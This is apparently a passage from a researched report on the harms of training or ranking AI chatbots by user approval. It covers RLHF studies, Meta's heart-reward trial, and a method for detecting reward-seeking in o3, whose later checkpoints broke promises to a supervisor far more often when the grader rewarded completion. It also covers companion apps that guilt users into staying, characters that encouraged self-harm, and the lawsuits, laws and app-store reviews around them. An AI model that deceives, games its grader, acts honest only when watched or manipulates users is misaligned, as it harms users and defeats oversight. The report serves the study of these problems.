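To support the claim that real people are vulnerable to similar tactics, Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025). It reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. That support is now much weaker, because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When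 they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll had also co-led the 2024 study with Williams. In the ICLR blog version of the review, they add that they don't dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Meta's experiment provides better evidence from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, which users of Meta AI can leave on a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight placed on predicted hearts during training, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 for all three.

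In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.3 version received 28% more hearts than the version trained without them. Its tone was more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 16% in offline tests, and its safety score also fell.

The chatbot also began saying goodbye too early. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Per 100,000 replies, that is about 2,080 more goodbyes and 28 more hearts. A reward based on conversation length would probably have trained the chatbot to keep people talking instead.

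Meta's experiment confirms that training a chatbot on approval can make it worse for real users in some respects. It did not test whether the chatbot manipulated anyone or treated vulnerable people differently.

### Models that look for what the grader wants

The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues may have learned a simple habit, such as encouraging anyone who sounds gullible. A reward-seeking model would instead do whatever its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, and on a marketplace that would include the voters. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves exactly like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

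Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. They make two copies of it and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learns the reverse. If the copies behave differently in the direction the grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader:

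grader gap = (rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards completion) − (rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards honesty)

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these results:

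| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore far more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. An operator who tested it under those conditions would have misjudged its character.

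The method also gave a larger gap for a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks than for the same model without that training. On a question of coding style, the average gaps in favour of the grader were 86 and 33 points respectively. On some of the other o3 tests, the increase during training was smaller or uncertain.

Højmark and colleagues tested coding and agent tasks, and they caution that a model may seek reward in one context and not another. Nobody has shown that votes from chat users produce the same tendency. In the LessWrong thread *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, someone replying for the team wrote that the method could also measure sycophancy, but that they had not explored such uses much. An operator that holds the weights of submitted models, as Chaiverse does, could try the method by giving two copies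 of a model opposite beliefs about whether voters reward flattery.

### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts

El and Zou's experiment is closer to a market because the audience chooses between two messages. They later presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper's title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the essay uses the ancient god Moloch to represent races to the bottom, in which competitors all end up worse off.

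In the sales task, a model reads an Amazon description of an electronic product and writes a pitch for it. In the election task, it turns a real candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it turns a news article into a post meant to attract likes. El and Zou instructed the model to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks. For each task, they used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

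The two models trained were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about eight billion weights. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, whose short biographies came from a dataset called PRODIGy. Many of the characters are fictional, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the disappointed actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

During training, the model wrote two messages from the same source and the 20 characters chose between them. El and Zou then used one of two methods:

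- **Rejection fine-tuning** discards the less popular message and trains the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning that preceded it.
- **Text feedback** does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages.

The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is therefore:

loss with text feedback = −log P(winning message) − Σᵢ log P(thoughts of character i)

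P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and the sum covers all 20 characters. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. A comment such as "I like that the case is soft" gives the model more information than a bare vote, because it identifies what won the vote. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost any developer on a marketplace could afford a run.

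### Small harms behind large percentages

El and Zou measured success by having each trained model compete against its untrained version. A 6.3% gain in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of choices instead of 50%. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the messages were harmful. The table shows the main results from their abstract, with the training runs and rates they are based on.

| Task | Gain over a 50% win rate | Increase in harm | Share of harmful messages |
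|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation up 22.3% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Social media | 7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation up 188.6% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% to 4.79% |

The increases in harm are relative to low starting rates. Out of 1,024 messages, they amount to about three more deceptive pitches, 13 more speeches with disinformation and 32 more posts with disinformation. Populist language was much more common to begin with, appearing in 26.7% of Qwen's speeches before rejection fine-tuning and 30.0% after.

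Only the social media row pairs a gain and a harm from the same run. In the sales task, the run that gained 6.3 points increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the run that increased it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. The election row understates the harm from the run that gained 4.9 points, which increased disinformation by 26.2%.

The sales figure is also fragile. GPT-4o judged each set of messages three times, and the whole increase for Llama's text-feedback run comes from one pass, which gave 1.76% before training and 2.73% after. The other two gave 2.54% both before and after. The social media result is much more consistent across passes. Qwen's disinformation rate was between 1.56% and 1.76% in every pass before training and between 4.69% and 4.89% after text feedback.

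Training did not always increase harm. Llama's social media posts won more likes after training, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.5% with text feedback. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. All the trained models beat their untrained versions with this audience, yet harm fell in seven of 20 comparisons. On average, populist language and deceptive marketing still increased, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

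So a model can become more popular without becoming less honest, and what the audience is like seems to matter a great deal.

### How far to trust the simulated market

El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one by Llama after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that training with simulated shoppers can make a model more persuasive to real ones. The test covered only the sales task and doesn't show that people preferred the deceptive pitches in particular.

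The automated judge used narrow definitions. It counted a speech or post as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The same rule would flag a correct number from another source and miss a false claim with no numbers in it. El and Zou compared the judge with human reviewers on 20 examples for each type of harm. Agreement was mostly around 90%, but the judge missed four of the ten posts that the reviewers considered unsafe. Several of the reported effects are only one or two percentage points, and 20 examples are too few to estimate error rates that small.

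The audience had little chance to penalise invented claims. In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A real buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller in future, but the simulated shoppers chose once and never received the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise such claims, which might reduce the harm.

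It is also hard to know how larger models would behave. A more capable model might follow the instruction to stay truthful more reliably, or it might find better ways to mislead people. El and Zou trained the larger GPT-4o-mini for sales and social media, but they report only its win rates. OpenAI's service refused to train it on election material.

### Approval without competition

El and Zou tested approval training, in which a model learns from whatever its audience prefers, though they attribute the harm to competition. During training, the two messages in each comparison came from the same model. No rival was learning at the same time, and no developer lost customers by being honest. They used the untrained opponent only afterwards, to measure the gain.

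Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. It misbehaved mainly with the users who rewarded it, which is the clearest evidence that training for approval can cause harm. Meta's researchers also tested approval training, in an A/B test that randomly assigned real users. Neither study involved a rival model, so a company with a monopoly could cause the same harm by training on its own users' clicks.

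Some of the harm in *Moloch's Bargain* may come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing, which might make it less careful whichever message the audience picks. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of choices against the untrained model's, but the share of deceptive pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%.

None of these experiments shows what competition adds. A developer whose rival also exaggerates might have to exaggerate more, or might win customers by telling the truth. The theory of competing providers allows both outcomes. An experiment could separate these effects by training four versions of the same model on equal numbers of examples.

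| Version | What it learns from | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | One of its own two messages, picked at random | – |
| Approval alone | Whichever of its own two messages the audience prefers | The effect of approval |
| Fixed rival | Its messages that beat a rival model that never changes | The effect of facing an opponent |
| Learning rivals | Its messages that beat rivals that are also training | The effect of rivals adapting |

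Suppose 2% of messages were deceptive in the random version, 3% with approval alone, 3% with a fixed rival and 5% with learning rivals. Approval would then account for one percentage point of the increase and the rivals' adaptation for two. If the rate with learning rivals were 2% instead, competition would have cancelled the increase from approval.

The researchers would need to run each version with an audience that chooses once and forgets, as El and Zou's did, and again with one that later learns which claims were false and remembers who made them. If rival models that learn caused harm only with the forgetful audience, the problem would be the lack of reputation more than competition itself. A further run could give winning models more traffic, and therefore more training data, as a marketplace does.

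The experiment would also have to be larger. Researchers would need about 3,800 messages from each version, nearly four times as many as El and Zou tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deception from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since one unusual run could look like an effect of competition. People would need to check the flagged messages against the original sources.

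## Character.AI and Talkie: companion characters, lawsuits and new laws

The experiments by Williams, El and their colleagues changed models' weights. On Character.AI and Talkie, two of the largest companion apps, most competition is between characters that users write, and thousands of characters can run on the same model.

A character on Character.AI consists mainly of instructions written by a user, much as on Chai. These instructions can include a greeting and sample dialogue, and the platform's model processes them with the conversation before each reply. The same model may therefore run both a jealous boyfriend and a patient Spanish tutor. Talkie works similarly. According to eSafety, its characters can imitate real or fictional people, and users can earn rewards that convert into virtual currency.

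Neither company has explained in detail how it ranks characters, but both apps show popular ones to people looking for a character to talk to. Character.AI also displays how many times people have chatted with a character, and these counts work as votes.

Personas can evolve faster than fine-tunes because writing one takes minutes and requires no training. They are also easy to copy. If a possessive boyfriend character becomes popular, other users can write their own version without seeing the original's instructions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found characters built around bullying, coercion and self-harm. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Uncovered's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* describes what the Bureau's reporters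 met on Character.AI, including a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and a "therapist" that insisted it was real.

If the operator deletes a harmful character, another user can recreate it the same day. Changing the shared model is more effective because it affects every character at once.

### What companions reply when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye.

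They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no premium extras at the time. The first five apps average 37.4%, the figure that news reports usually quote, and including Flourish lowers the average to about 31%. The abstract of the October 2025 version gives 43%, but that version's results still give 37.4%. De Freitas (2026) later summarized the work in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* and gave the figure as "over one-third".

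The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

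| The companion's reply | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
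| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times must refer to the number of messages, since time spent rose about sixfold and word counts sevenfold.

The "one more thing" reply kept people writing by making them curious, while the other replies tended to make them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment wasn't the reason they stayed. Among 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

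Competition could remove the clingiest replies, because people who feel trapped say they would quit the app. It would do little against the "one more thing" reply, which kept people chatting longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit. This reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. De Freitas's 2026 summary reports that people were less curious when they noticed the manipulation, so warning users might help.

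The curiosity reply would have a small effect on a ranking. In two of the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, about 12% included a goodbye. If the reply adds 82 seconds to those conversations and nothing to the rest, the average conversation becomes about ten seconds longer. A platform with millions of conversations could detect that difference, and it would raise a model's score in a ranking based on time spent.

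The study doesn't show that competition produced the manipulative replies, because the researchers tested only popular characters on Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Unpopular ones may behave the same way. The researchers could check by saying goodbye to popular and unpopular characters that run on the same model. If the popular ones were more manipulative, popularity would be a more likely explanation than the model.

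### Lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, alleging that his conversations with one of its characters had contributed to his death. She also sued Google, which had rehired the company's two founders. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' words. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several brought by other families, without disclosing the terms.

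Kentucky's attorney general sued the same month. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes parts of the complaint that became public in October. The complaint alleges that in 2025 characters told a user worried about their weight to starve, and encouraged self-harm in another user who was thinking about it. Some of the users were children, according to the complaint, which doesn't specify which ones. Character.AI has since added tools for users in crisis, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the alleged behaviour when testing the app.

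In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s having open-ended conversations with characters. The Spark, a newsletter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, says the announcement came a week after the Bureau published a story about the platform, and that the company cited recent reports and regulators' concerns. Character.AI was also facing the families' lawsuits, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most.

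Some of the teenagers went elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers of small companion sites, several of whom were recruiting Character.AI's users on Reddit. One of them, Dennis Colley, said, "You'd be stupid not to, right?" Minh Luong said his site, OpenCharacter, gained its first 10,000 users through Reddit comments and a few paid influencers. The site let people connect their own models, including ones without safety guardrails. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Garcia, called the competition for these users "a race to the bottom".

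These sites are still small. OpenCharacter has about 100,000 users, and Seewa AI had nearly 400. The limits on minors may therefore have reduced harm overall, even if the teenagers who moved to these sites are now less well protected. Nobody has counted how many teenagers moved and how many stopped using companions.

### The bankruptcy and the chat histories

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, along with possible liability from lawsuits. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according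 to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

The accounts suggest that running costs were a bigger problem than lawsuits. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so these two costs alone would have caused a loss of more than $4 million a month. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and legal costs account for an unknown part of the difference. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

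Character.AI had high engagement but couldn't earn enough from it. Every reply costs money to generate, so a user who chats for four hours a day on a free account is expensive to serve. Landymore (2026), in *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*, reports that the company responded with more advertising, tighter usage limits and cheaper models. A ranking that rewards long conversations can therefore hurt the platform as well as its users, unless the platform charges for chat time or sells ads alongside the chats.

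In November, during the dispute over Character.AI's sale, 42 state attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to block a sale of chat histories that included 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026). A coalition of states had told the court in October that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Character.AI said in a blog post after the filing that the platform was still running and that it was looking for the best way forward for its community.

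Privacy is the most obvious concern, but a buyer could also train a new model on the most engaging conversations and so reproduce the manipulative behavior of characters that no longer exist.

### Talkie and its removal from Apple's store

Talkie belongs to MiniMax, the Shanghai company whose programming models were listed earlier among the most used on OpenRouter. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Talkie had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026.

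In November 2026, ABC News in Australia and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published a joint investigation. According to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), company documents seen by the reporters put average use of Talkie and Xingye at more than 70 minutes a day. The documents also showed that MiniMax had designed the app to deepen users' emotional bonds, according to Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026). A separate Herald Sun report says Talkie suggests replies for users to send, and that these steer conversations towards flirting. A flirtatious conversation on such an app doesn't prove that the user wanted one, and a model trained on it would learn from words the app had supplied.

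The allegations about children come mostly from their parents. 凤凰网's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the investigation, describes a 12-year-old girl who asked a character for its worst insults. It called her worthless. When she said she was crying, it apologised, praised her looks and told her she belonged to it. Another mother said her 13-year-old had sexual role-play conversations every day and became distressed when she lost access to the app. The mother contacted about 20 therapists, looking for one who understood attachment to AI.

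Many children could have encountered such conversations, though these cases can't show how common they are. In a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, about 3% of British children aged 8 to 14 had visited Talkie within a month. Talkie's rules prohibit sexually explicit content and the bullying of minors. Apple's and Google's stores both rated the app 18+, but users could state their own age.

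Apple removed Talkie worldwide after the reporters asked it for comment, citing sexual content. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives the same reason. MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story the Express Tribune carried. Talkie remained on the web and on Google Play, where it has more than 50 million downloads, and copies already installed on iPhones kept working. The removal therefore made it harder for Talkie to gain users but did not protect most existing ones.

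### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

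California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators to publish their procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. They must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. For users they know are minors, operators must take reasonable steps to prevent certain sexual content and give a reminder every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

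The three-hour reminders would rarely reach a typical user. In New York, someone who spends Talkie's average of 70 minutes a day would never see a second notice, even if she spent them in one sitting. Luong said only the top 1% of OpenCharacter users spent three to four hours a day on it. Neither law stops a platform from ranking characters by conversation length.

China's rules govern how companion characters are designed. In July 2026, according to The Express Tribune, the government banned intimate AI relationships for minors and ordered platforms to limit emotional dependence and addiction. A draft published in December 2025 would also have prohibited companies from making dependence a design goal and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled their human-like agents in response to the regulations. Many Chinese users protested because they had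 become attached to their characters, as users of GPT-4o had.

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. These bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation covers systems that distort behaviour even if that wasn't their objective, so it can apply when user votes select a manipulative tactic that nobody planned. Keeping someone online for another 82 seconds almost certainly isn't significant harm, but talking a vulnerable teenager out of seeking help could be.

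### Who answers for a submitted model

On a marketplace, the developer who trained a harmful model and the platform that showed it to users could each blame the other. The New York and California laws place their duties on the operator that offers the companion to users, so an operator would need a suicide-prevention procedure even if outside developers supplied every model on its platform.

Lawsuits over injuries are less predictable. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. A platform might argue that a submitted model is like a user's post, but the model's replies are new text that the platform generates on its own computers. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The argument would be weaker still if the platform's own router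 had decided which users talked to the model.

The developer of a submitted model could still face a claim like those in Garcia's case, where the judge allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component in Character.AI's product. Since January 2026, another California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

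Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Those duties cover only the modification. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a developer would have to fine-tune it on roughly 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, one 50,000th of that amount, is plenty to make a model flatter its users. Almost no submitted model would reach the threshold.

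The bans on manipulation have no such threshold. They cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so they can apply to a platform however small the fine-tune. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers medically diagnosed psychological harm. It generally exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business. If a hobbyist uploads such a model and a company builds it into a paid app, an injured user would normally have to claim against the company.

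A contract can divide the cost between the platform and developers, for example by making developers repay the platform for harm their models cause. But a student with a popular fine-tuned model probably couldn't pay a wrongful-death settlement, so in practice the platform would pay most of it.

### Do legal costs arrive in time?

Character.AI announced its limits on minors 20 months after Setzer's death and agreed to settle with his mother about three months later. In the earlier traffic example, which had three-hour rounds of voting, the flattering variant took over in less than a week. Lawsuits are too slow to counter selection at that speed, so they can influence what spreads only if companies expect them and change their ranking rules in advance.

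Whether they do depends on the size and likelihood of the penalty. Suppose a manipulative character earns a company an extra $50,000 a month for 30 months, after which a court orders it to pay $2 million. If the company values each month's money 1% less than the previous month's, the extra income is worth about $1.30 million today and the payment about $1.48 million. The company therefore profits on average if the chance of having to pay is below about 88%. Few injured users sue, and those who do have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

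A company that can't pay a judgment in full has even less to lose. If it has only $500,000 left when the judgment arrives, the most it can lose is worth about $370,000 today, so it would profit from the character even if it were certain to lose in court. Character.AI's creditors and the people suing it may now be competing for the same limited assets. Seewa AI was earning roughly $100 a month when its developer spoke to the Bureau. New York's maximum penalty for a single day would exceed ten years of that revenue, but the authorities would have to notice the site first.

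Large companies have more to lose in lawsuits and can learn from earlier defendants. Stan counts more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI and cites $375 million in verdicts against social media companies. Lawsuits may therefore restrain wealthy platforms but leave small ones to serve the riskiest users.

Regulators and app stores can act before a court decides who caused a harm. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled features because of new rules rather than lawsuits. Talkie disappeared from Apple's store the day after reporters sent Apple their evidence, according to 凤凰网, but by then the app had been available for about three years.

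## Entry review at the mobile app stores, the GPT Store and Civitai

Apple could remove Talkie from its store within a day because it controls what the store offers. It also uses entry review, a set of checks that an app must pass before users can reach it. Google's Play store works similarly. OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom chatbots, has had looser checks. Civitai, a website for sharing and rating fine-tunes of image models, has exercised the least control. Popularity affects what users find on all four platforms, so their records help show how well entry review can limit what spreads through users' choices.

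### What the app stores check

A developer sends Apple an app and a description. Apple's software checks the app for malicious patterns and similarities to existing apps, and human reviewers compare it with the company's guidelines. Apple also reviews updates, and it checks unfinished versions before developers can give them to outside testers through its TestFlight service. It blocked more than 2.5 million of these unfinished versions in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

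Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app and repeats checks after publication. The two companies' figures for 2025 count slightly different things:

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before publication | 2.09 million submissions | 1.75 million apps |
| Fake or spam ratings and reviews blocked | about 195 million | 160 million |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | more than 80,000 |

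Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* shows that review is largely quality control. Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected 23% of them. About 65% of the rejected submissions broke performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features. Only 7% broke safety rules.

The number of apps a store blocks is also a poor measure of how many it misses. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that the number Google blocked fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million, which Google attributes to its defences discouraging people from submitting bad apps. The number would also fall if more bad apps got through. Finding out which happened would require examining a random sample of the apps in the store.

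### Bought votes and copied apps

Approval doesn't guarantee that users will find an app. In an average week of 2025, only about 164,000 of Apple's 2.2 million apps appeared in the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fake popularity. Apple blocked about 15% of the ratings and reviews it processed because it judged them fraudulent. It also kept about 11,500 apps off its charts and 7,800 out of its search results, which reduces their traffic even if they stay in the store.

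Besides using fake accounts, developers can pay real people. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020) examines services that pay users to install an app and carry out tasks in it. These campaigns can inflate installs, daily use and session length. The researchers found signs that the campaigns improved apps' standing in the store, and that Google enforced its policy laxly. A marketplace that ranks models by the time users spend with them would be open to the same manipulation.

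Popular apps also attract imitators. Apple tells developers in its guidelines to come up with their own ideas, and it later barred them from using another developer's icon, brand or product name without approval (9to5Mac). In 2025 it rejected more than 371,000 submissions as copies, spam or otherwise misleading. *A Multi-modal Neural Embeddings Approach for Detecting Mobile Counterfeit Apps* (Rajasegaran et al., 2019) compared the icons and descriptions of about 1.2 million apps on Google Play and found 49,608 that closely resembled one of the 10,000 most popular apps. Of those, 2,040 contained malware. Blind voting makes it pointless to copy a model's name, but developers can still copy its behaviour. Chai encouraged this by sharing past winners' solutions.

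Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. It cited fraud for 54% of them and removed another 43% in a clean-up of outdated apps. It removed only 360 for sexual or pornographic content. Developers appealed 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says most of the apps in these appeals were illegal or fraudulent. That may explain why it restored so few, but its reviewers could also have rarely reconsidered their mistakes.

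### Nudify apps

Google Play and Apple's App Store both ban nudify apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, usually women who haven't consented. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, found 55 of these apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store (Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026)).

Apple and Google had banned these apps, but their stores were also promoting some of them. In April the group searched for words such as "undress" and tested the apps that came up. About 40% could show women nude or barely dressed. When a tester typed "AI NS" into Apple's search box, the store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several nudify apps. Both stores ran advertisements for nudify apps, according to Campaign for Accountability's April release, and both take a cut of what users pay.

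In its next investigation, the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two on each store, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) reports that the accounts had access to 135 nudify apps, with or without parental controls. The controls depend on age ratings, which are based on developers' own descriptions of their apps. Both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "deepfake", but the testers also used ordinary phrases such as "AI photo editor". The apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, but that includes people who installed them for innocent purposes, so it doesn't measure how many people used them to make nude images of someone.

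Some developers had hidden the feature from reviewers. AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, examined a Google Play app that offered hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it from its store page got an ordinary photo editor, while those who arrived through certain ads on Meta's platforms could get a tool for making sexual images. The group linked 444 app records to the same network, of which 27 were still on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store on 11 September 2026 (林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*). A server controlled which version each user saw (Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*). Apple said the apps had complied with its rules during review and that the developers changed them afterwards. This tactic is common, and Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for changing after approval.

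Outsiders exposed most of these violations. Apple removed 19 apps from the network after WIRED told it which web domains they used. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies letters about 13 apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026), and Apple replied that it had removed three of them (InternetUA, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026). In an earlier case, Apple removed three apps only after reporters at 404 Media sent it links. Apple tightened its written rules on hidden features and nonconsensual images three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment.

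These cases make the stores seem to miss more than they do, because the press rarely covers apps that reviewers reject. Google had also removed most of the apps in the November case before WIRED contacted it. Still, the Tech Transparency Project needed only a few test accounts and a list of search terms, and the stores could have run the same searches.

Even prompt removal has limits. Apps that the stores took down kept working on the test phones. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) describes a survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half of whom said they had used such tools to make at least one image. Many of the teenagers already knew how to reach the tools through messaging apps or websites.

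### Grok and Ex-Human

Apple treated a much larger developer differently. In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some minors. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove Grok and the social network X from their stores. Apple instead contacted the developers privately and demanded a plan for moderating content.

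xAI submitted an update, and Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then judged that X had largely fixed its problems but that Grok hadn't, and warned that it could remove Grok. It approved a later version. The public learned of this only when NBC News obtained Apple's letter to the senators, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. NBC also reported that users could still get around some of the new restrictions by rewording their requests.

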